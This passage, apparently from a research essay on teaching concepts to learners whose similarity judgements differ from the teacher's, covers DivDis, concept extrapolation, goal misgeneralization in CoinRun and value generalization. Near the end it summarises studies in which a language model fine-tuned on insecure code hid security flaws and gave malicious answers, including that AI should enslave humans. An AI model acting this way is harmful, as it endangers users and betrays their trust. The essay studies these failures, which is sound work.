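The reply to the charge of circularity is that the teacher can ask the learner. Quine's test with rewards and penalties is one way to do this. Dasgupta's interactive teacher needs even less, because it only checks how the learner classifies cases and never reconstructs the learner's ordering. In the eight-object example, asking the learner to classify the six unlabelled objects would reveal every disagreement that matters to the lesson. I think this reply answers the charge, but it replaces an impossible requirement with several demanding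 ones.

To adapt, the teacher must first suspect a mismatch, which the participants in the study by Marti and colleagues mostly failed to do. The learner must also stay the same between the quiz and when it uses what it has learned. The simulated students in GRADE had fixed grids, but a child who sorts blocks by shape when the teacher asks may sort them by colour when tidying up.

The teacher also needs a list of the cases to ask about. This is easy for eight blocks and at least possible for a fixed collection of photographs, but it is much harder when the learner can create new cases, as the learner with the pot of red paint can. That learner might classify all eight blocks as the teacher does, and box only the round ones, until it paints a round blue block red or saws the corners off a square one. The teacher could not have learned from a quiz about the original blocks what the learner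 would then count as success. Either the teacher would have to foresee the paint and the saw, or the learner would have to notice that the lesson didn't cover the new case and ask about it.

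## The view that the learner should keep rival readings open

A learner can notice that a new case falls outside its lesson only if it remembers that the lesson had more than one reading. In the eight-object example, the learner sees that A (round, red, large) is a "yes" and B (square, blue, small) is a "no", settles on colour without keeping track of the other readings, and labels every other block by colour. It could instead list the readings that fit the two labels, find the blocks on which they disagree, and either ask the teacher or act cautiously.

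Depending on its weights, a nearest-neighbour learner can arrive at any of four rules from A and B: "round", "red", "large", or "shares at least two features with A". Suppose a learner instead keeps all four and asks about E, which is round, blue and small. Only "round" makes E a "yes", so if the teacher says "yes", the learner can drop the other three rules and sort every block correctly. If the teacher says "no", the learner needs one or two more questions. To correct the original learner, the teacher had to work out what it was attending to and then label two more blocks, E and F. Here the teacher only has to answer the learner's questions.

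### Diversify and Disambiguate

A neural network can represent too many rules to list. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, proposed a way to find a few that differ in ways that matter. They imagine a program that learns to tell cows from camels using photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. Sorting by animal and sorting by background both fit these photographs perfectly. Ordinary training produces only one rule, usually one based on the most conspicuous feature. Labeling a single photograph of a cow in the desert would show which rule the teacher meant.

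The method, DivDis, needs a second set of unlabeled photographs from the setting where the program will work. These make the search manageable because two rules that give the same answers on all of them count as one. If C and D were the only new blocks a learner would ever meet, its 64 possible extensions would shrink to four.

The program consists of a shared network that extracts features from a photograph and several output layers, or heads, which each give their own answer. Training penalizes every head for errors on the labelled photographs, so all the heads learn to fit them. It also penalizes each pair of heads for giving related answers on the unlabelled photographs. The second penalty is their mutual information:

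I(f₁, f₂) = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

Here p(a, b) is the share of unlabelled cases to which head f₁ gives answer a and head f₂ gives answer b. Suppose the unlabelled cases are the eight blocks. If one head sorts by shape and the other by colour, each of the four combinations of answers covers a quarter of the blocks. Since 1/4 = 1/2 × 1/2, every logarithm is zero, and so is the penalty. The penalty is 1 bit if both heads sort by shape, and also if one head always gives the opposite answer to the other. Lee and colleagues chose this penalty because a head that merely contradicts another still relies on the same feature.

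An optional third penalty keeps each head's share of "cow" answers close to an expected level, so that no head calls everything new a cow. Training minimizes the sum

Σ errors on labelled cases + λ₁ Σ mutual information + λ₂ Σ departure from the expected shares

where λ₁ and λ₂ are weights that the engineer sets. The program then ranks the unlabelled photographs by how much the heads disagree about them, Σ |f_i(x) − f_j(x)|, asks for the labels of the top few, and keeps the head that gets the most right. A person can also choose a head without any new labels, by looking at which part of a picture each head relies on.

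### What DivDis achieved and what later work found

In one test, the program had to tell waterbirds from land birds. Lee and colleagues removed every training picture of a waterbird on land or a land bird on water, so the background predicted the label perfectly. They changed a collection of celebrity faces in a similar way. On the group of pictures each method handled worst, DivDis was more accurate with 4 labels from the new setting than two fine-tuning methods were with 128.

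Much of the difference arises because DivDis used the labels only to choose between two complete rules it had already learned, whereas fine-tuning had to construct the intended rule from them. DivDis had also trained on the unlabelled pictures, which the other two methods didn't use. Still, training the heads to disagree was essential. When the researchers trained two networks separately and then chose between them in the same way, accuracy on the worst group of birds was 36 per cent, compared with 82 per cent for DivDis. Presumably both networks had learned to recognize the background.

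The advantage was smaller when the misleading feature was not a perfect guide to the label. On the original face collection, DivDis got 55 per cent of the worst group right, compared with 81 per cent for a competing method. But the other method needed extra labels showing each picture's group, and its score fell to 41 per cent when its designers tuned it without them.

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, independently tested DivDis and D-BAT, a similar method that looks for a second rule that disagrees with the first as often as possible. Both methods depended heavily on how often the misleading rule and the intended rule agreed on the unlabelled cases. On pictures that combined a handwritten digit with a car or a truck, DivDis worked best when the rules agreed on half of these cases, and D-BAT when they agreed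 on none. At other proportions, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. When the rules agree on all of them, neither method can work, because no unlabelled case separates the two rules.

Replacing the best network with the second best also lowered accuracy by up to 20 points. With its second-best network, DivDis scored 49 per cent on its worst group of birds, compared with the 82 per cent that Lee and colleagues had reported, though the two experiments may have differed in other ways. Adding heads didn't help, since the score stayed between 48 and 52 per cent with three, four or five heads. These tests favoured the method, because Benoit and colleagues assumed that somebody would always pick the best head.

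DivDis needs unlabelled cases on which the rules often conflict. Suppose cows and camels are equally common in the new photographs, and only one photograph in twenty shows an animal against the wrong background. The animal rule and the background rule then have a mutual information of 0.71 bits, not far below the 1 bit of two identical rules. Training will therefore push the heads away from the pair of rules that the teacher needs to choose between.

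Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) also deal with misleading features that predict the label perfectly. In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, they propose learning a set of concepts that disagree selectively. This aim is more suitable than independence if only a few new cases are in dispute. Two members of the team, Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, founded Aligned AI, an Oxford company that has been developing the approach under the name "concept extrapolation".

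### Smiling faces and doubled digits

Concept extrapolation means extending a concept from the setting where someone defined it to one where its features no longer occur together. According to *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), all human concepts outside mathematics refer to collections of correlated features. As long as the features occur together, nobody has to decide which of them the concept depends on. Armstrong uses the term "model splintering" for the breakdown that follows when they stop occurring together.

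In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Armstrong illustrates this view with a program that gets rewards for pictures. In its training pictures, smiling people have the word "happy" written across them and unsmiling people have the word "sad". Later the program becomes able to change the captions, and can produce an unsmiling face labelled "happy". Its rewards so far don't show whether such a picture is a success. Armstrong wants the program to then generate several possible interpretations of the reward. A teacher training a program to read would have meant the caption, even though the smile may look like the obvious choice.

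Armstrong also explains why the program shouldn't list every reading in advance. In his second example, each training picture shows one digit above another, either two zeros, labelled "zero", or two ones, labelled "one". People see two features, the upper digit and the lower digit, but hundreds of fragments, such as the upper left curve of a zero, are also enough to classify the pictures correctly. If the program is then given unlabelled pictures of a zero above a one, it has a reason to separate the upper digit from the lower. If the unlabelled pictures instead show digits made of half a zero and half a one, it has a reason to separate left from right. The unlabelled pictures therefore show which of the many possible readings are worth keeping apart. Armstrong says settling on exactly two readings is a human judgement about which features matter.

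Aligned AI turned the first example into a public benchmark called HappyFaces. A program gets labelled pictures in which caption and expression always agree, and unlabelled pictures in which they sometimes conflict. It must return a classifier for each feature. A program that has only learned to read captions scores 75 per cent, because it classifies every caption correctly but only half the expressions. The company reported that DivDis did best when caption and expression conflicted in about half of the unlabelled pictures, and that its own method, then unpublished, could work with fewer such pictures. Benoit and colleagues' independent results support the first claim, but they didn't test the second. The task is also easier than it would be elsewhere, because entrants know in advance that there are two features to find.

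### Asking the teacher or acting cautiously

Once a learner has a list of readings, it can ask the teacher which is correct. For example, it can show the teacher, for each reading, a picture that scores highly on it. One answer then rejects a whole reading instead of only labelling a picture.

If nobody is available to answer, the learner can do only what every reading permits. A learner unsure whether to box round blocks or red ones can box A and C, which are both round and red, and leave out B and H, which are neither. It sets the other four aside until the teacher comes back, which avoids mistakes but leaves half the work undone.

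Another option is to score each action by its average value over the readings. If an action is worth 10 on one reading and −6 on another, its average is 2, so the learner will take it. A more cautious learner that judged actions by their worst score would do nothing. Averaging works well when a single action can satisfy both readings, and badly when an action that succeeds on one reading does serious harm on the other.

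### Aligned AI's game-playing agent

Aligned AI has tested its approach on CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and gets a reward for reaching a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) had used the game to study agents that learn an unintended goal. The coin was at the right end of every training level and was moved only after training, so "get the coin" and "go to the right" fit the training levels equally well.

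*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) describes what happened when the company added its algorithm, ACE. The agent first trained on levels with the coin at the end. It then explored 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, without rewards, and ACE compared what it saw there with the situations that had earned rewards in training. This produced two candidate goals, one corresponding to going right and the other to getting the coin. A person looked at a typical picture for each and chose the coin. The agent then practised for 100,000 time steps, using its own estimate of that goal as the reward. The table gives the results on 50,000 test levels.

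| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves or jumps right at random | 55.50% |
| Standard training only | 59.13% |
| ACE, maximizing the average of both goals | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person chose the goal | 71.70% |

The company calls this a more than fourfold improvement because ACE beat the agent that always moves right by 16.20 points, while standard training beat it by 3.63. ACE's gain over standard training was 12.57 points, and the ACE agent still missed the coin in 28 per cent of levels. The paper doesn't include an agent trained with real rewards on levels with moved coins, so it is unclear how many of these misses came from pursuing the wrong goal and how many from monsters and lava.

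ACE's best agent also practised on the new levels, unlike the standard agent, but this practice was tiny compared with the 200 million time steps of the original training. In one level, the ACE agent turned back for a coin behind it, while the standard agent kept jumping against the wall at the right. The change of goal is therefore more likely than the practice to explain most of the gain. The paper also states that its solution uses no new reward information. This is true of the averaging agent, but the 71.70 per cent result depended on a person's answer.

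All of these figures come from the company and cover one game. ACE was proprietary, so outsiders couldn't repeat the experiment from the paper. Kahn (2023), in the *Fortune* article *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it’s achieved a major breakthrough*, reported the result but cautioned that it still had to hold up in real-world testing. The article describes ACE as testing which candidate goal better accounts for the new data. In the published experiment, however, a person chose between the goals, and the new levels came without rewards, so they couldn't have favoured either goal.

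Another, much simpler remedy is to vary the training examples. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that when the coin was placed at random within the last fifth of each training level, the agent learned to go for the coin wherever it was. A teacher who can vary the examples like this doesn't need a learner that lists rival goals. But the teacher has to realize during training that the coin's position matters, and ACE is meant to help when nobody has realized this.

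### When the teacher's concept is missing from the list

The coin experiment worked because "get the coin" was one of the two candidates. The main objection to the approach is that a learner can list only the readings it can represent, and it judges by its own standard which of them differ. If the teacher's concept isn't on the list, asking which reading is correct won't add it. For this reason, Benoit and colleagues consider finding the candidates the most critical stage.

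Requiring a learner's rules to differ does little to help it find the right one, as the eight blocks show. Suppose the learner's first rule is "red", and it wants a second that fits A and B, accepts four of the eight blocks, and has no mutual information with "red". Nine extensions meet these conditions, including "round", "large", and the set of blocks with an odd number of the features round, red and large (A, E, G and H). All nine incur a penalty of zero, so the learner's own bias determines which one it finds.

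Keeping rival readings open can leave a learner worse off than settling on one. Suppose the learner lists "red", "large" and "odd", but the teacher means "round". The learner asks about E, and the teacher says "yes". Of the three rules, only "odd" fits E, so the learner adopts it and stops asking. It then gets four of the other five unlabelled blocks wrong, whereas a fixed choice of "red" would have got three of them wrong.

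Benoit and colleagues prove that, for n new cases, a learner can have 2n − 1 rules, no two of which agree on more than half of the cases, and none of which matches the intended rule better than chance. With 1,000 new cases, 1,999 very different readings may therefore all be useless. Real networks do better because their biases favour some rules over others, but the biases have to suit the task. In one experiment, the team used D-BAT on the same training pictures with two kinds of network and two sets of unlabelled pictures. With one unlabelled set, the first network scored 89 per cent and the second 57. With the other, they scored 55 and 77.

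Measuring how varied the learner's hypotheses are won't show whether the teacher's concept is among them. *GEAR* (2025) scores a list of hypotheses by the average number of different predictions they make for each input, so a list of near-duplicates scores about 1. On the six unlabelled blocks, "round", "red" and "large" score 2, the maximum for yes-or-no answers. The score is still 2 if "odd" replaces "round", the teacher's concept.

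Inspecting the readings is also an imperfect safeguard. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that classifiers trained to detect a concept inside a neural network often achieve high accuracy while relying heavily on features that merely occur alongside the concept. The same could happen when a person chooses between two pictures. A picture of the game agent touching the coin would look right whether the candidate goal was to get coins or to get anything round and yellow.

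The learner can discover that its list is incomplete if the teacher's answers contradict every reading on it. DivDis doesn't check for this, since it keeps the most accurate head even when all of them are poor. It also requests labels only for cases on which its heads disagree, so it may miss errors they share. If the teacher means living animals, a head that sorts by animal and one that sorts by background will both label a plastic cow on a lawn as a cow, and DivDis won't request the teacher's label for it.

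A more careful learner would check its chosen reading on new cases picked at random. But if that reading is wrong about one case in twenty, the learner needs labels for 59 such cases to have a 95 per cent chance of finding a mistake, whereas four labels were enough to choose between two heads. This problem didn't arise for the maze program that Rane and colleagues tested, because they had given it the right construal in advance.

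### What new data can add

Defenders of concept extrapolation reply that the list doesn't have to stay fixed. New data can lead a learner to separate features that it had treated as one, as in Armstrong's doubled digits. Franklin and colleagues consider it essential that a system keep retraining while it is in use. *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, which is about Aligned AI's method, gives the example of a program for recognizing tanks that seems to have used the brightness of the photographs instead. Extra unlabelled pictures are supposed to produce better hypotheses and show people which features the earlier ones relied on. When a reader asked how this works, the answer was that a forthcoming paper would give the details.

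The reply is reasonable when the teacher's concept depends on something that varies in the new data and that the learner can detect. A learner that has seen only round red blocks and square blue ones might treat roundness and redness as a single feature. After seeing a square red block, it has a reason to represent them separately and can then list both as possible readings.

More data won't help if the relevant features keep occurring together. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) tested this with artificial data, where a program had to tell useful features from misleading ones. As the data's diversity rose from 0.1 to 0.6 on the paper's measure, the program's accuracy in choosing features rose from 20 to 100 per cent. Increasing the sample from 200 to 2,000 also helped, but made less difference once the data were diverse. A few photographs of cows in the desert would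 therefore help a learner more than another thousand of cows on grass.

Data also can't make up for a feature that the learner's senses don't record. No number of black-and-white photographs will teach a program which blocks are red if red and blue come out as the same grey. Unlike a learner that has overlooked colour, this program won't treat any case as unclear until the teacher's answers look inconsistent.

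A concept is harder to learn from unlabelled examples when it follows a convention. Photographs of thousands of containers would show a learner that height, width, material and neck size vary independently, but not where English speakers stop saying "jar" and start saying "bottle". The learner can use these features to build a reading, but still needs labels to find the boundary. The same is true of many goals, because what people want done with their possessions depends on agreements that may not be visible.

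### Many questions and irreversible mistakes

A longer list is more likely to include the teacher's concept, but it is also harder to use. If the learner can always find a case that divides the remaining readings evenly, it needs only eight questions for 256 readings. Among the blocks, every case separates one of the four nearest-neighbour rules from the other three, so the learner may need three questions where an even division would need two. If the learner considers all 64 extensions possible, it has to ask about every unlabelled block.

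A cautious learner can also do less on its own as the list of readings grows. With two readings, it could deal with half of the blocks while it waited for the teacher, but with all 64 it has to set aside every block the teacher hasn't labelled. A learner therefore needs some bias to keep the list short, and the shorter the list, the more it matters that this bias matches the teacher's.

How short the list of readings can safely be depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose a question takes up time c of the teacher's, a wrong action causes a loss L measured in the same units, and the learner's preferred reading has a probability p of being wrong about the case. Asking is worthwhile when pL is greater than c. If a question takes one minute and a mistake takes a thousand minutes to repair, the learner should ask whenever p is above 0.1 per cent. But p has to include the probability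 that all the listed readings are wrong, which the learner can't work out by comparing them with each other.

Keeping rival readings open matters less when a mistake is easy to undo, because the teacher can correct it and the learner gains another example. A learner can take a wrong block back out of the box, but it can't restore a square block after sawing off the corners to make it round. It would therefore have to ask before sawing, even if every reading it held allowed this. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong acknowledges that it is easy to construct examples in which concept extrapolation fails, mainly because there are too many options and the consequences of a bad decision are too serious.

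He also treats the method as unfinished. *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (Armstrong, August 2026) proposes a small research team that would need grants or investment, with academically rigorous solutions among its intended results. One of the abilities he wants to develop is recognizing when a situation differs from the training examples in a way that matters to the goal. A learner without that ability won't ask about the saw, no matter how many readings it has kept.

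## How much a mismatch in similarity costs

Whether a teacher should spend time answering questions, or finding out how a learner sees things, depends on how much harm an unnoticed mismatch would do. If a mismatch only slows the learner down, the teacher can make up for it with a longer lesson. If no number of examples can overcome it, the teacher has to change either the examples or the learner. Sucholutsky and Griffiths derived a formula for the number of comparisons a mismatched learner needs, and it allows for both possibilities.

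### The price of flipped answers

Suppose a teacher and a learner both know n objects, and each represents them as points in its own d-dimensional space. Only the teacher can see a new object, and the learner has to work out where it lies among the others. The teacher may only answer triplet questions, such as "Is the new object more like the robin than like the trout?" If the answer is yes, the learner rules out every point in its own space that is closer to the trout than to the robin.

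Even a learner whose ordering matches the teacher's needs a minimum number of answers. Each pair of the n known objects defines a boundary between the points closer to one object and those closer to the other. These n(n − 1)/2 boundaries divide the d-dimensional space into roughly n^(2d) regions. Each answer can at best halve the number of remaining regions, so the learner needs about 2d log₂ n answers to find the right one. The minimum is therefore on the order of d log n, a result that Sucholutsky and Griffiths take from Jamieson and Nowak.

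Now suppose that teacher and learner disagree about a share e of all triplets, so their agreement rate is 1 − e. The learner doesn't know which of the teacher's answers would come out the other way in its own space. Sucholutsky and Griffiths treat this like a noisy telephone line that turns a yes into a no, or a no into a yes, with probability e. According to information theory, each answer sent over such a line can carry at most 1 − H(e) useful bits, where H is the binary entropy:

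H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

To locate the new object, the learner therefore needs at least on the order of

d log n / (1 − H(e))

triplets. Dividing by 1 − H(e) multiplies the minimum as follows.

| Share of flipped triplets, e | Useful bits per answer, 1 − H(e) | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.12 | 8.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.029 | 34 |
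| 0.45 | 0.0072 | 138 |
| 0.5 | 0 | unbounded |
| 0.7 | 0.12 | 8.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 1.9 |

With 1,000 objects in ten dimensions, d log₂ n is about 100. A matched learner would need on the order of 100 triplets, a learner that flips 10 per cent of them about 190, and one that flips 45 per cent about 13,800. Mismatch therefore looks like a minor problem at the top of the table and a barrier in the middle.

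At the bottom of the table, a learner that flips nine answers in ten loses no more than one that flips one in ten, because it could reverse everything it hears and then be wrong only a tenth of the time. Sucholutsky and Griffiths therefore predict a U-shaped curve for few-shot learning (learning a new category from a handful of labelled examples). Learners that agree with the teacher very often or very rarely should do well, and those in between should do badly. Learners that rarely agree must know to reverse the answers, though. If they took the answers at face value, they would do worst of all.

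### Random and systematic mismatches

The proof compares the minimum numbers of triplets, not the numbers learners actually need, so a learner with a lower minimum can still need more triplets. Engineers can get close to the theoretical limit of a noisy line by using carefully designed codes, but a parent naming animals doesn't use such a code. The formula also concerns a harder task than learning a concept, because the learner has to place the new object relative to all the others, when only a few of those comparisons decide its category.

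The formula can be far off, as the eight blocks show. If ties that only one party sees count as flips, an agreement rate of 62 per cent makes e 0.38 and the multiplier about 24, yet two well-chosen labels, for A and F, are enough. If every example comes from the source in which shape and colour always go together, teacher and learner agree on every triplet and the multiplier is 1, but no number of labels will correct the learner about D, E, F and G.

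The formula goes wrong because it treats flips as independent accidents. Accidents tend to cancel out over many examples, but all the flips between this teacher and this learner come from their different weights for shape and colour. What matters is therefore how often an example separates the two features. If a share q of the examples does so, the number that a teacher needs for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one is

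ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q)

This comes to 299 examples when q is 1 per cent and 2,995 when it is 0.1 per cent. When q is zero, no number is enough. The calculation doesn't depend on the share of flipped triplets. But a systematic mismatch, unlike random flips, has a common cause, and once someone has found it, the mismatch can be easy to repair because a single change of weights removes all the flips.

Real mismatches seem largely systematic. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) asked people and image-recognition models to pick the odd one out of three pictures. When two pictures came from one narrow category and the third from another, models trained to classify pictures or match them with captions agreed with people in 82 to 94 per cent of cases. When all three came from broadly different categories, agreement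 ranged from 36 to 57 per cent across the models they tested. Guessing would give 33 per cent, and people agreed with each other 62 per cent of the time.

One classifier placed pictures of lizards close to pictures of some plants and fruits because their textures, colours or backgrounds were similar. If someone used a lizard to teach this network the concept "animal", it would probably accept some fruit too. Its narrow categories had much the same boundaries as people's, so it could have learned a narrower concept easily from the same kind of example. A single agreement rate for the whole network would hide this difference between broad and narrow concepts.

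### Few-shot learning in 491 models

Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested their prediction on 491 image-recognition models. They measured each model's agreement with people using about 425,000 similarity judgements from 1,200 participants, who compared pictures in six collections. The models then had to learn the hundred categories of another collection from 1 to 80 labelled pictures per category. The five models that agreed most with people did far better than the five closest to the average at every number of labels, including 80 per category.

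The five models that agreed least with people also did better than those with average agreement. The following table shows the same pattern for three tests of robustness, with models grouped by triplet agreement. The figures are percentages of pictures that the models classified correctly.

| Test pictures | Five most like people | Five nearest the average | Five least like people |
|---|---|---|---|
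| Natural photographs that usually fool such models | 44.6 | 18.4 | 30.0 |
| Paintings, toys, statues and other renditions | 54.3 | 41.8 | 50.2 |
| Black-and-white sketches | 40.3 | 29.9 | 37.0 |

This looks like the predicted U, but it matches the theory only loosely. The theorem puts the bottom of the curve at an agreement rate of one half. The statistical test put it at the average agreement across the 491 models and checked whether performance rose with the squared distance from that average. Two of the three measures of agreement were correlations, where zero, rather than one half, indicates no relation.

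The left arm of the U may also have a simpler explanation. Sucholutsky and Griffiths report that all four models in the collection from a family called BEiT combined very low agreement with high few-shot performance. The bottom five may therefore consist mostly of one family that learns well for reasons unrelated to agreement. The table shows the same dip in the middle for photographs that fool models, although the theory predicts that robustness to them rises steadily with agreement. Sucholutsky and Griffiths suggest that this dip appears because the test scores answers only as right or wrong, not by how badly a model misjudged each picture.

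All of this evidence is correlational. The models differed in design, size and training, and some of these differences affected both agreement and performance. For example, models trained to imitate another model's outputs tended to score higher on both. After controlling for accuracy on ordinary pictures, the correlations between squared distance and the three robustness tests were only 0.16 to 0.18. The relation was stronger for learning from a single example, where alignment predicted about 20 per cent of the variance. It weakened when the new categories were items of clothing, and weakened further for handwritten digits, which look nothing like the pictures people had compared.

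### Equal scores and different behaviour

An average over 491 models doesn't show whether any one of them has learned the intended rule, which is what an engineer who trains a single model needs to know. D'Amour and colleagues examined how much an ordinary test reveals. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on the same pictures with the same settings. They changed only the random seed, a number that fixes the arbitrary choices in training, such as the network's starting values. They then gave all the copies stress tests, which use inputs chosen to show what a model relies on. They did the same with 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that had first been trained on 300 million pictures. These copies also differed in how the researchers chose the starting values for the last stage of training.

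| Test pictures | ResNet-50: average accuracy (standard deviation) | BiT: average accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out pictures | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Heavy pixelation | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Familiar objects in unusual settings | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The copies scored almost the same on ordinary pictures, but the ResNet-50 copies' scores varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated ones. A copy's score on ordinary pictures did little to predict its score on altered ones. BiT's extra data helped, making it much more accurate throughout. The extra data also reduced the variation between copies on pixelated pictures, but not on pictures with altered contrast, where the BiT copies differed more than the ResNet-50 copies.

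Models with similar accuracy could also give different answers. Two copies of ResNet-50 disagreed on 16 per cent of the ordinary pictures and 51 per cent of those showing objects in unusual settings, although all the copies were about equally accurate on the unusual pictures. They classified only about a quarter of these correctly, so many of the disagreements on them were probably between two wrong answers.

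The team's language experiment measured similarity directly. They trained the language model BERT from scratch five times, then fine-tuned each version 20 times, training it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular task. The resulting 100 programs scored how similar two sentences are, and their scores on new sentences had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.90 with people's. The researchers then compared "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and with "a man is walking", and did the same for other professions. Each comparison amounts to a triplet, since it shows whether a program rates a doctor as more like a woman or a man.

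Some programs relied heavily on gender stereotypes and others much less. The correlation between a program's answers and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. In another task, working out whom a pronoun referred to, the correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 even though accuracy varied only from 96.0 to 96.5 per cent. In both tasks, a program's accuracy was a poor guide to how much it relied on gender.

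The ResNet-50 comparison is causal because the copies differed only in the seed. It shows that a teacher can't detect a mismatch with people by running more tests of the usual kind. The experiment doesn't measure how much harm the mismatch does, because D'Amour and colleagues compared the programs with each other rather than with a human ordering.

### Changing a model's ordering

To find out whether models learn better because they judge similarity as people do, researchers have to change how a model judges similarity and measure the effect on its learning. Muttenthaler and colleagues first adjusted a large image-recognition model to match 4.7 million odd-one-out choices made by 12,340 people. The adjusted model agreed with people on 61.7 per cent of new choices, and the researchers estimated the best possible score at 66.7 per cent. They then used it to answer ten million such questions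 about other pictures, and trained several other models to match both its answers and its confidence in each.

The retrained models agreed with people much more often, especially in comparisons between broad categories, where agreement rose from 36–57 per cent to 66–69 per cent. For example, they treated lizards as less similar to fruit and more similar to other animals than before. The researchers then gave the models one labelled picture for each category in ten collections, including birds, flowers and pets. Retraining improved performance in 32 of 40 comparisons. The largest gain was in telling breeds of pets apart, where one model became 2.7 times as accurate. The retrained models also did better on new varieties of familiar categories and, by up to 9.5 percentage points, on photographs that such models usually misclassify.

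This is better evidence about cause than the study of 491 models, because it compares each model with itself before and after the change. It supports the view that mismatch makes learning from few examples harder. But the gain may not come entirely from the closer match to people's standard of similarity, because the large model that supplied the answers may also have passed on general knowledge about pictures. Training the same models on answers the large model gave before it was adjusted to people would help to separate the two effects. The experiment also doesn't test the left arm of the U, because the researchers moved their models a long way towards people and didn't check whether a small move would have made things worse.

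Eight of the 40 comparisons did not improve, and Muttenthaler and colleagues caution that matching human judgement perfectly may not always be desirable. Sucholutsky and Griffiths make a similar point about predicting protein folding, where a model should match the laws of physics and human intuitions help little.

### Which values change together

Developers of language models also teach by example when they train a model to be honest or considerate. The model may treat other values as more or less similar to the one being taught. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, measured these similarities for 66 values from a document by the AI company Anthropic on how its models should behave. They trained four language models on 49 of the values, one at a time, and repeated the experiment with a different training method.

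To see how training on one value affected another, they used 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommended different actions. Suppose a model follows the second value in a share a of the relevant scenarios before training, and in a share a′ afterwards. The effect is then

G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if a′ ≥ a, and (a′ − a) / a otherwise.

If a model follows a value 60 per cent of the time and training raises this to 80 per cent, training has closed half the gap to 100 per cent, so G is 0.5. If training instead halves the rate to 30 per cent, G is −0.5.

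Liu and colleagues then tried to predict these effects from how similar the values were before training. One method used a program to convert written descriptions of the values into lists of numbers and compare the lists. Its similarities had a rank correlation of only 0.05 with the effects. The best method used the activations of the model to be trained, which are the numbers it computes internally. For each value, the researchers measured how the activations differed between responses that supported the value and responses that opposed it. They counted two values as similar if these differences were similar. The resulting similarities had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the effects.

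A correlation of 0.45 accounts for about a fifth of the variation in ranks. Any method of this kind could have reached at most 0.89, because it gives the same similarity in both directions, while training on honesty may affect kindness differently from how training on kindness affects honesty. Measurement noise, which this limit doesn't include, may lower the best achievable score further.

Training on one value caused the changes in the others, since the researchers compared each model before and after training. The link between those changes and similarity is correlational, because nobody altered the similarities to see whether the effects would follow. A program compared the written descriptions, so their low score doesn't directly measure human judgement, and a person might have predicted more from them. A program of the same kind predicted considerably better when the researchers gave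 it examples of responses instead of descriptions, although it still had no access to the model's activations.

The same similarities also helped predict how firmly a model held to a set of values. Liu and colleagues trained one model on 64 sets of six values, inserted into a conversation a response that violated the set, and checked whether the model returned to its values. Models trained on sets of similar values returned to them more often (correlation 0.43). Similarity of the written descriptions did not reliably predict this (correlation 0.12, p = 0.37).

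### Narrow lessons with broad effects

Sometimes a model extends a lesson much further than its teachers expect. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, on 6,000 programming tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code for more than 80 per cent of new tasks. It also gave malicious answers to 20 per cent of a set of questions unrelated to programming, sometimes claiming that AI should enslave humans. The original model never gave such answers, and training on secure code had no similar effect, so the insecure examples caused the change.

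The 6,000 examples fit both "write insecure code when someone asks for code" and "harm the person who asks". The model's broader behaviour suggests that it had learned something closer to the second rule. Betley and colleagues distinguish this from goal misgeneralization, in which a model pursues a goal that improved its performance in training but departs from what people intended, as when the game agent went right instead of fetching the coin. The models trained on insecure code, however, did harm in scattered ways that served no particular goal.

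The lesson spread further to new questions that more closely resembled the training examples. In another experiment, Betley and colleagues trained models to continue sequences of numbers. The continuations they learned from came from a model instructed to be evil, and often included numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. The trained models gave the most malicious answers to unrelated questions when those questions had the same format as the number tasks.

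Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured this resemblance inside the models. Before the harmful training, they recorded a model's activations for the training examples and for 822 new questions. The closer a question was to the centre of the training examples, the more malicious the model's answer tended to be after training. Across twelve combinations of model and training data, the rank correlation between distance and maliciousness averaged −0.73. The relation would be weaker for single questions, because the researchers averaged the answers in groups of up to 20 questions and reported the layer of each model that gave the best result. However, they found a similar pattern in many other layers.

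Distance might also be a proxy for something else, such as how open-ended a question is. Open-ended questions did lie closer to the training examples for three of the four sets of training data, but not for insecure code. Li and colleagues provide better evidence of a cause by changing the format of the training examples while keeping their content. For instance, they turned a piece of bad medical advice into a short computer program that returned the same advice. Training on the advice itself, which looked more like the test questions, produced more malicious answers than training on the same content as code. Changing the format reduced the misbehaviour by 52.5 per cent on average. This shows that format affects how far a lesson spreads, but a new format changes more than distance, so it doesn't prove that distance is responsible.

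### More examples or different ones

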